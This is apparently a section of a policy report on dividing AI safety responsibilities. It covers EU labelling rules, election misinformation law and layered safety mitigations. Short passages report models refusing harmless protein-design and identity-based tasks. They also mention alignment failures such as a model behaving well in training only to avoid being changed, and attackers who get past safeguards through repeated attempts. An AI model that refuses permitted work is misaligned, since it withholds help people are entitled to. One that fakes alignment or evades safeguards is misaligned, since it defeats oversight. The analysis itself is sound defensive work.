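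By Anthropic's account, the method behind the June shutdown would score low on the first question because weaker models produced the same results. Anthropic had a financial interest in that conclusion, so an independent body should do the scoring. Agreeing on the scale beforehand would at least limit the next dispute to the facts of the case.

### Where monitoring cannot reach

Monitoring requires keeping records of what people ask, and those records can contain medical, legal or commercial secrets. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly because some attacks only become visible across many requests. It restricts the use of this data to safety work and logs every time an employee looks at it. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy still has a drawback, because some business customers do not want a supplier to store anything.

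One compromise is to run the monitoring software on records that stay in the customer's own storage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, describes such a system, but the system was not yet generally available. Until it is, some security customers can use the model with no data stored, which protects their secrets but makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate misuse.

A company that runs a model entirely on its own computers may send the developer no information. The company then has to do the monitoring itself, including checks on its own employees, and outsiders may learn of a failure only if someone reports it. A contract can require the company to keep records and disclose serious incidents, though the developer will have trouble checking that it does.

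Serious faults in open-weight models are even harder to correct after release, because the developer may not know who has a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, warn known users and ask websites to remove the old files, but it cannot make anyone install the correction.

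## Public policy and the division of responsibility

A developer cannot make people install a safer version of a model they have downloaded, and it has no authority over its competitors. A government can impose the same duty on every company in a market and demand information that companies would rather keep private. It can also fund research and public services that no company would profit from, and let injured people claim damages.

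Common duties are useful because a company can lose customers by being cautious. A "marginal-risk" clause allows a developer to consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors have started to do so. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor of general-purpose models, discussed these clauses with companies in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports the Office's view that a company could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Without a supervisor, each company would decide when its rivals' behaviour justified lowering its own standards.

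Public bodies also have a better claim to decide how safe a model must be. Weidinger and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as unacceptably toxic speech, so any safety threshold raises a political question about whose view should prevail. They also note that someone treated unfairly by a language technology may be unable to seek redress because nobody can explain the model's output. A court can at least order the company to hand over its records.

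### Why one developer cannot settle misinformation

Suppose 1,000 false messages spread the day before a local election, telling voters that polling stations will close at six o'clock instead of ten. People wrote 400 of them themselves, one company's chatbot wrote 300, and other models wrote the remaining 300. If the company made its chatbot refuse all these requests, it could prevent at most 300 messages. If the people behind 200 of those switched to another model, it would prevent only 100. The numbers are invented, but any single developer's refusals are limited in the same way.

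A developer can do more to prevent misinformation when nobody intends to deceive. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and researchers, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions about voting. The experts judged about half the answers inaccurate. Those models are now old, but a developer can still reduce this kind of error by having its model direct voters to the official source.

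### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deals with the origin of content rather than its truth. Its main duties fall on providers and deployers. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, even if another firm trained the model. A "deployer" is an organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a newspaper. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which includes companies that build products on somebody else's model.

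| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Supplier of the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark artificial text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Supplier of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video | Professional user | 2 August 2026 |
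| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Professional user | 2 August 2026 |

All these duties now apply. The grace period for older systems to comply with the marking rule ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while smaller firms face the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office takes over in some cases, such as when one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it uses.

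A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The Commission and a board of member states have accepted it as adequate, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Those of the labelling section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, and many small firms. DeepSeek and Midjourney are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must show each national authority that its own method is good enough.

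The false polling message could escape nearly all these rules. Someone who posts it from a personal account has no duty to label it, because the Act excludes private, non-professional use. A hidden mark wouldn't help much either, because the message is so short. One of the experts who led the drafting of the code told Euractiv that marking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A message about closing times needs about 20 words. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, the Commission's final guidelines also exempt AI-generated translations from marking, so versions of the message translated into five languages could all be unmarked.

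The rule on published text has another gap. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, text needs no label if a knowledgeable person has examined its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. A spelling check is not enough. This exemption is sensible for a newspaper that verifies the articles it drafts with AI. A dishonest publisher could claim to have done the same, but it would then have to accept legal responsibility for the text.

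### Do labels work?

The evidence so far comes from experiments, because the EU's duties are too new to have measurable effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

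Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI was the author. Most people in that group believed the label, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they persuaded the other participants. This is a reasonable response, because an argument is no weaker for having come from a machine. But it means that a label offers little protection against a well-written argument based on a false claim.

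Labels about whether a claim is true do better. Martel and Rand (2024) combined experiments with more than 14,000 people and found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by about a quarter. The warnings also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. But somebody has to check each claim first, which may take too long when a claim appears the evening before an election. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) also found an "implied truth effect", in which people trusted unlabelled false headlines more when other headlines carried a warning. AI labels could have a similar effect if only honest users apply them.

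AI labels are most useful when people need to know where content came from, as with a recording of a candidate's voice. They also help investigators and researchers measure how much AI-generated content is circulating. For a message about polling hours, a link to the official hours would help voters more than a label.

### What platforms can be made to do

A hidden mark informs the public only if the platform showing the content reads the mark and displays a notice. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The guidelines on Article 50 call for professional users to protect labels through contracts with their distribution partners, according to Reed Smith, but a private person who reposts a video has no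 such contract.

Some governments have made platforms directly responsible for identifying AI content. Since September 2025, China has required them to check files for AI marks and to label suspected AI content even if it is unmarked. California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to show users the provenance data in images, video and audio, but not text, from January 2027.

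The EU has broader rules in its Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The case took two years, and none of the three findings concerned false posts. The case suggests that regulators can enforce transparency rules more easily than they can judge whether a platform has done enough about misinformation.

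Voluntary measures are quicker to introduce than legal duties, but a company can drop them just as quickly. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and ended the programme that April. A legal duty would have prevented this, but it would have given the government influence over who checks political claims.

### Election law and free speech

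In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The US communications regulator fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges, including voter suppression.

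The regulator based its case against Kramer on the false caller number displayed on people's phones, so it did not have to prove that anyone had been deceived about the election. The fines may discourage others, but they came months after the vote, too late to help a voter who had stayed at home.

Laws that target false political content face a stronger objection, because the officials who enforce them must decide what is true and may have an interest in the answer. Curl and Rozenshtein's warning that nobody can easily define "misleading" without taking a political side applies directly to these laws. Courts in the United States protect many false statements for this reason. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the leading opinion recommended answering false speech with true speech.

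A California law failed on these grounds. In 2024 the state banned materially deceptive election content for a period before each vote and required a label on parodies. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks, noting that the required label would have filled the screen in the video at issue. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post.

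One reply to the objection is that correcting a falsehood takes time. There may not be enough of it to correct a false poll closing time spread on the eve of the vote, as there would be for a lie about a candidate's tax policy told months earlier. Legislators can also choose narrower targets, such as lies about voting procedures. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Poll closing times are public record, so a court can establish the truth without judging anyone's politics.

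Lawmakers can also require disclosure instead of banning content. The AI Act allows a discreet notice on satire and fiction, so the disclosure doesn't have to spoil the work. Anthropic has also designed its text watermark so that nobody can trace it to a person or a chat, which protects anonymous critics. Disclosure still burdens speech, because experiments show that readers believe true headlines less when they carry an AI label. Someone who writes in a second language and uses AI to improve an accurate article could lose readers.

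Narrow laws against political misinformation are easier to defend than broad ones, but they do not cover most of it. Criminal law should probably be this narrow, and the gap it leaves is a reason to improve voters' access to reliable information.

### Media literacy and journalism

Teaching people to recognise false news can work, at least for a while. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people in the United States and India a short list of tips, such as checking the source and looking for other reports. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false news by 26.5% in the American group and 17.5% in a well-educated online group in India, but had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample. The benefit shrank over the following weeks, and the tips made some people slightly more doubtful of accurate news.

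Advice to look for spelling mistakes or clumsy writing is much less useful now that a model can produce a polished article in seconds. Checking who published a claim still works. A voter can check a rumour about polling hours against the town's website without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the rumour.

This assumes that a reliable source exists. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) uses a simulation to argue that a small rise in belief in reliable news can do more good than eliminating belief in false news, because most of the news that people see is reliable. For example, suppose that one news item in 100 is false, and that people believe 30% of false items and 60% of true ones. Per 100 items read, ending all belief in false items would remove 0.3 mistaken beliefs, while raising belief in true items to 61% would add about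 one correct belief.

The calculation treats all beliefs as equally important, so it underrates a single falsehood that keeps thousands of people from voting. It is still a good argument for public support of journalism, particularly in towns with no newspaper or radio station to publish a correction. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local paper closed, which they attribute to weaker scrutiny. This adds some indirect support, although they did not study misinformation. Public money creates a risk of government influence, which an independent fund with fixed multi-year grants can reduce.

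### Dividing duties along the supply chain

Many actors could have reduced the harm from the polling message before it reached a voter. For each actor, the table below compares the steps it could take with those that European law or published guidance expects.

| Actor | What it could do | What the law or guidance expects |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Record where its texts come from | The model's developer must publish a summary of its training content |
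| Developer | Train the model to send voters to official sources | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| Host of open-weight models | Remove versions made for deception | Guidance from Partnership on AI treats hosting as a role of its own |
| Company that builds the product | Supply the model with the official hours | Mark the output and tell people they are dealing with an AI |
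| Professional user, such as a news site | Check the hours before publishing | Label text that no person has reviewed |
| Private user | Check before sharing | No duty under the AI Act |

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer must tell companies that build on its model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and provide a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply most of this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

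Organisations that use "high-risk" systems will have further duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. These systems include those used in hiring and education and those intended to influence how people vote, so a party's persuasion chatbot could qualify. The organisation must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also report any serious incident it finds immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities. These reports would give suppliers information about real use that they often lack. The EU has postponed these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

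The EU's new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent divides responsibility more precisely. A supplier breaks the law if its system is meant for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes and the supplier has no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. An organisation that uses the system breaks the law only if it uses it to make such images. Making suppliers responsible for foreseeable misuse and organisations that use the system responsible for deliberate misuse closely resembles the starting point that Curl and Rozenshtein suggest for AI in general.

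Responsibility for open-weight models has to be divided among more actors. In 2024 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub. The guidance distinguishes the model's provider from the adapters who fine-tune it, the hosting services that distribute it, and the developers who build applications with it. The separate role for adapters matters because they can remove the original developer's safeguards. The guidance is voluntary, so it is most likely to influence companies and volunteers who already want to act responsibly.

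### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern a much smaller group, the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its strictest requirements only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Start | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
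| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state office that can also write detailed rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Mostly January 2027 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

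The audit is Illinois's main addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets standards for auditors' competence and checks for conflicts of interest. Under all three laws the developer still writes its own framework, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a company to disclose and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Companies have previously weakened their promises to pause development, and this rule would at least require them to explain such changes.

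None of these laws would help with the polling message. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and misinformation about a local election falls far below that. New York's law does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a class. Illinois gives victims no right to sue. Its attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The public may learn little from incident reports. New York exempts them from freedom of information requests, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes an annual summary, starting in 2028, that will contain only anonymised and combined information. Secrecy may encourage honest reporting, but it makes it harder for a deployer to find out whether its supplier has had problems.

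California, New York and Illinois can still influence the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to write a different safety framework for each state. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The laws' future is uncertain, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

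### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can point to somebody else. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. Several parties contributed to the New Hampshire calls, but only Kramer knew the whole plan. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician told NBC News that he had not known how Kramer would distribute it. The phone company carried the calls but did not write them. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs supplied a general tool with many legitimate uses, and it suspended the magician's account, Bloomberg reported.

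Weidinger and colleagues placed much of the responsibility on developers, since few others had the skills, money and access to examine a model. This argument is still strong for the largest closed models. A company that rents one cannot inspect its training data and sees only the test results that the developer chooses to share. Article 53 reduces the imbalance by making developers share information, but reading a document is a poor substitute for testing the model's internal workings oneself.

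Open-weight models weaken the argument about access because anyone with enough computing power can examine and modify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best of them only three to 12 months behind the leading closed models. People who adapt or host these models therefore have duties that hardly existed in 2021. The developer cannot recall published weights, so its responsibility falls mostly before release. After that, it should warn users about faults it discovers, but it is unfair to blame it for every altered copy.

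The argument also fails when a deployer knows more about the setting than the developer does. If a town moves a polling station from a school to a library, the election office knows the new address weeks before it could appear in any model's training data. An office that puts a chatbot on its website should supply the new address and test the answers in every language its voters use. The developer can reasonably be expected to make the model use that address rather than an older one from its training data. A failure by either party could cause a wrong answer, so the office should keep records of the information the model received.

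When duties are divided by knowledge and power, victims must still work out which company to sue. Joint and several liability partly solves this problem by letting a victim recover the full amount from any company that shares legal responsibility. The companies then divide the bill among themselves. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules give companies a reason to settle their responsibilities in contracts beforehand instead of denying them after an incident.

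The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It could help someone injured by a medical chatbot, and families have brought similar claims under US law against makers of companion chatbots. A person who misses an election because of a false message has no claim under the directive. The damage from misinformation is often spread across so many people that no individual would sue, and regulators and public institutions therefore have to do more to address it.

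### Societal resilience

Societal resilience means coping with harms that were not prevented. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made it a fourth pillar of research. The 2025 edition had three: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The contributors made the change because growing numbers of malfunctions and cases of misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The spread of open-weight models increased the need for resilience.

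The new pillar covers monitoring AI systems in circulation, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent and trace its actions. Most of the examples concern security. Software companies could fix flaws faster, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders so that someone with dangerous instructions cannot get the materials. These measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

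The same reasoning applies to the polling message. An election office can publish the opening hours early in one well-known place, staff a telephone line the day before the vote, and agree in advance with local radio stations and platforms on how to issue a correction. If voters have gone home because they believed the polls had closed, a court may be able to extend the hours. None of these steps requires knowing who wrote the message.

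A fair objection is that resilience moves the cost from the companies that create a risk to the public that suffers it. A small town may have to pay for a telephone line because a developer saved money on testing. The Singapore Consensus partly supports this objection, since it also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. Governments could respond by charging large developers and platforms a fee to fund public defences, as some countries charge banks for financial supervision. The fee would be hard to set because nobody has a good estimate of how much of the harm comes from AI.

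Evidence that resilience measures reduce harm from AI is also scarce, but local institutions can test their own measures. An election office could run a drill in which it gives a harmless invented rumour to a few volunteers, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long the staff take to notice it and broadcast a correction. If that takes a day and a half, the office is not ready for a rumour that starts the evening before the vote.

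## What happens when mitigations are combined

No safeguard works every time. A classifier misses some dangerous requests, a tired lawyer overlooks an invented citation, and a correction on local radio doesn't reach every voter. Organisations therefore combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. This can make a harm far rarer if the safeguards fail in different cases, but extra safeguards add little if they share a weakness. Some safeguards also weaken others or block people who mean no harm.

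*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of layered mitigation in nuclear power, cybersecurity, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. In all these fields, accidents can be very harmful, the technology is complex, and nobody can predict every threat. This is also true of a model that could help someone make a weapon, but not of a chatbot that only sorts a clinic's messages, which may need fewer layers.

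### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, and its holes are weaknesses. A hazard reaches someone only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, such as filing a legal document without checking it. Others are older faults in the organisation, such as a firm's habit of leaving no time for checks.

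The model reflects Reason's view of human error. In the medical journal *BMJ*, Reason (2000) contrasted the "person approach", which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, with the "system approach", which examines their working conditions and builds defences against the errors they are bound to make.

People who use the Swiss cheese model don't always agree on what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health care quality professionals who said they knew the model well. They were volunteers, so they may not be typical. Their answers matched Perneger's reading about two thirds of the time, while guessing would have matched it half the time. 89% said that plugging a hole would make a system safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice. An AI company can do either, by repairing its first two filters or adding a third.

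Bengio and colleagues apply the Swiss cheese model to AI, with slices for training, deployment, monitoring after release and societal resilience. They compare the approach to preventing infections with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. They caution that it mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs or on people's ability to think for themselves. One likely reason is that these risks often involve no single event that a barrier could stop. For example, someone might gradually give up making decisions because a chatbot's advice is usually good, even if the chatbot never gives a harmful reply that could be blocked.

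The Swiss cheese model also fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for holes in the defenses and remembers where they are. In Reason's version the holes open and close at random, and Perneger notes that this draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action.

### The arithmetic of three layers

The numbers in this calculation are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach a chatbot with three layers of protection, and each layer misses 10% of the requests it sees. If the layers fail independently, 1,000 requests pass the first, 100 pass the second and 10 pass the third:

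0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of the requests defeat every layer, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Let h be the share of requests that defeat all the layers, and q each layer's miss rate on the rest. Then h + (1 − h)q = 0.10, so when h is 0.05, q is 0.0526. The share that gets through all three layers is:

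h + (1 − h)q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

About 501 harmful requests now succeed instead of 10, even though each layer would score the same as before if the company tested it alone. A fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only about one more request, while halving the shared weakness to 2.5% would stop about 250.

### Repeated attempts and false alarms

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

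1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

These figures are also illustrations. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure, or worse by repeating a request that will never work. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten tries could get past AI safeguards about half the time. Operations staff can limit the number of attempts. If they close an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding before needing a new account.

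False alarms add up in a similar way. If three filters each block 1% of harmless requests, and they make these mistakes independently, together they block about 3%:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297

A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block almost 30,000 of them instead of 10,000. The effect is worse for an AI agent that needs permission at every step. If each of ten steps has a 3% chance of a mistaken refusal, about 26% of harmless tasks will stop before they finish.

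A company can also change how it combines the filters. In the next illustration, each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 1% |
| Three independent filters, any of which can block | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three independent filters, two of which must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
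| Three identical filters | 10% | 1% |

Blocking content that any one filter flags makes sense when a single miss could be catastrophic. Requiring two filters to agree may be better for a problem such as rude language, where mistaken blocks can do as much damage as misses.

### Why layers fail together

Layers built from the same labelled examples can miss the same harms. Suppose a developer uses one set of examples to filter the training text, teach the model what to refuse and train the output classifier. If the annotators didn't recognise "Does your father know you post these?" as a possible threat, all three layers may miss it. Training one layer on labels from people who receive such messages can help it catch threats that the others miss.

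Layers can also share a model, or use models that make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in companies that use AI to write, defend and test software. It describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed in the same cases, so buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others favours those similar to itself.

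Two language models can make the same mistake, which is a problem for any company that uses one to check the other. If a chatbot invents a plausible court decision and a law firm asks a second chatbot whether the decision exists, the second may say it does. A search of a court database can also fail, for example because a record is missing, but that has little to do with how plausible the citation looks.

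Combined mitigations may share assumptions that are hard to spot, which can make them fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions with seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a model behaving well during training only to avoid being changed, or answers being no easier to judge than to produce. According to the paper, three of the cheaper techniques (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) are vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because they rely on the same training process.

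Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai found only one condition that could clearly defeat both: what the model learned in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way. Their analysis is exploratory. They judged whether each technique was vulnerable without estimating probabilities, and they knew of no leading model whose developer had used debate in training. Their finding is still a reason to value a somewhat weaker technique if it fails in different cases from the techniques it is combined with.

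Measures at different levels are often more independent of each other than several filters in one product are. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's filters worked. But a regulator who relies entirely on a developer's own tests will miss the same problems as the developer.

### When safety measures harm minority groups

A safeguard can work as intended and still cause harm elsewhere. Two 2021 studies found this in attempts to make language models less toxic, meaning less likely to produce insults, threats and other abuse.

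Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four such methods to GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high.

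The researchers traced the problem to the labelled data. Annotators who didn't know African-American English often marked it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments mention minority groups in order to attack them. The methods therefore steered the model away from the dialect and from mentioning these groups, as well as from abuse. Speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write for such a model to understand them.

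Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that reducing toxicity made a model worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed more often with high scores from the automatic toxicity classifier. If a team kept lowering the score beyond that point, most of the text it removed could be harmless.

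Both studies used models much weaker than current chatbots, so their numbers are out of date. But biased labels can still skew a new classifier. Corrections can also go too far, as Felkner and colleagues found when they trained models on tweets about LGBTQ issues.

Newer models don't always improve. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested whether models refused harmless tasks when told to take on the identity of someone from a particular social group. These refusals fell sharply in later Llama models and fell in newer Qwen models, but rose in Gemma 2. The medium-sized Gemma 2 model refused 13% of the time on a task about offensive language.

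### Over-refusal in biology

Over-refusal also affects researchers whose work resembles something dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Each group of three prompts asked for similar work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a risky organism, and either a toxin or a protein from a highly dangerous organism. In May 2026, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

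A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at telling these prompts apart. The researchers measured that with Youden's J, which in this setting amounts to:

J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts.

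J has a weakness as a measure of safety, because the high-risk prompts were also legitimate research requests. A scientist might design a protein to bind to a toxin and neutralise it. A low score may therefore reflect a reasonable decision to help. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that models should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even these.

The study also shows how hard it can be for a customer who sees only a refusal to tell which layer produced it. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code. Weidener and colleagues think this points to the company's software as a whole rather than the model's case-by-case reasoning.

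### Defences that undo each other

A fix for one risk can increase another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models, each defended against one kind of risk, such as harmful content, bias or leaks of private data. Of 166 checks for effects on other risks, 77% found a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. Defences against bias often increased privacy risks, while privacy defences had more mixed effects on bias.

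Simple tests could miss the damage. A model might refuse a direct question about private data but reveal the data when the researchers used an extraction technique. A company that asked only direct questions could conclude that its model had become safer when it had become easier to exploit.

Order matters too. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences one after the other to six models. For each pair they calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

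share reversed = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first)

A value of 1 means that the original risk has fully returned, and a negative value means that the second defence reduced it further. In 57 of 144 combinations, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first defence. This happened in 30 of the 48 combinations that began with a fairness fix, 18 of the 48 that began with safety training and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy measure.

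Applying a form of adversarial safety training after a fairness fix reversed between 19% and 72% of the fix in all 12 cases. The effects of other combinations depended on the model. A method for removing private data increased the safety risk in a small Gemma model that had already received one kind of safety training, but reduced it in a larger Gemma model. These results show that a developer should repeat its old tests after adding a new defence. The researchers trained each combination only once, and the largest models had about eight billion parameters, so the counts do not establish how common such conflicts are in leading chatbots.

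Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quick way to predict some problems without retraining a model. It involves two questions:

1. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness that the later one removes?
2. Does the later defence overwrite the changes that the earlier one made?

Some methods mark a model's ownership by teaching it a secret response to unusual inputs, but adversarial training can weaken that response because it teaches the model to ignore such inputs. In 30 new combinations of defences, a method for predicting whether they are compatible was 86% accurate, compared with 36% for the simpler assumption that defences are compatible if they act at different stages. The tests used classifiers, but the method's questions are useful for chatbots too. For example, if a deployer has a second model rewrite every answer in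 plain language, the rewriting may erase a watermark that the developer put in the choice of words.

### Testing a combination

One way to test combined mitigations is to remove one layer at a time and see what changes. Experiments by Welbl and colleagues allow this comparison for three layers. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, the second steered the model's internal activity away from toxic text, and the third generated up to four answers and chose one that a classifier rated acceptable. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic.

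| Layers in use | Probability of toxic text |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| All three | 8% |
| All except steering | 8% |
| All except training data filter | 23% |
| All except output filter | 37% |

Removing the output filter worsened the result the most, while removing the steering made no difference on this measure. Steering did slightly lower the average score of the worst continuation, but a company would have to decide whether that outweighed its drawbacks. The strictest data filter also had a major drawback, since it left only 22% of the original documents.

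A team should record which cases get past each layer. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of the same 1,000 harmful test requests. If they fail independently, about ten requests should get past both. If 60 do, the filters share a weakness, and reading those 60 requests may reveal what it is.

Testing each layer alone is still useful because it makes faults easier to find and repair. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, since safeguards that work alone can create new weaknesses when combined. For example, an input filter might check a request before another program translates it, so that neither the filter nor the model handles the original language well.

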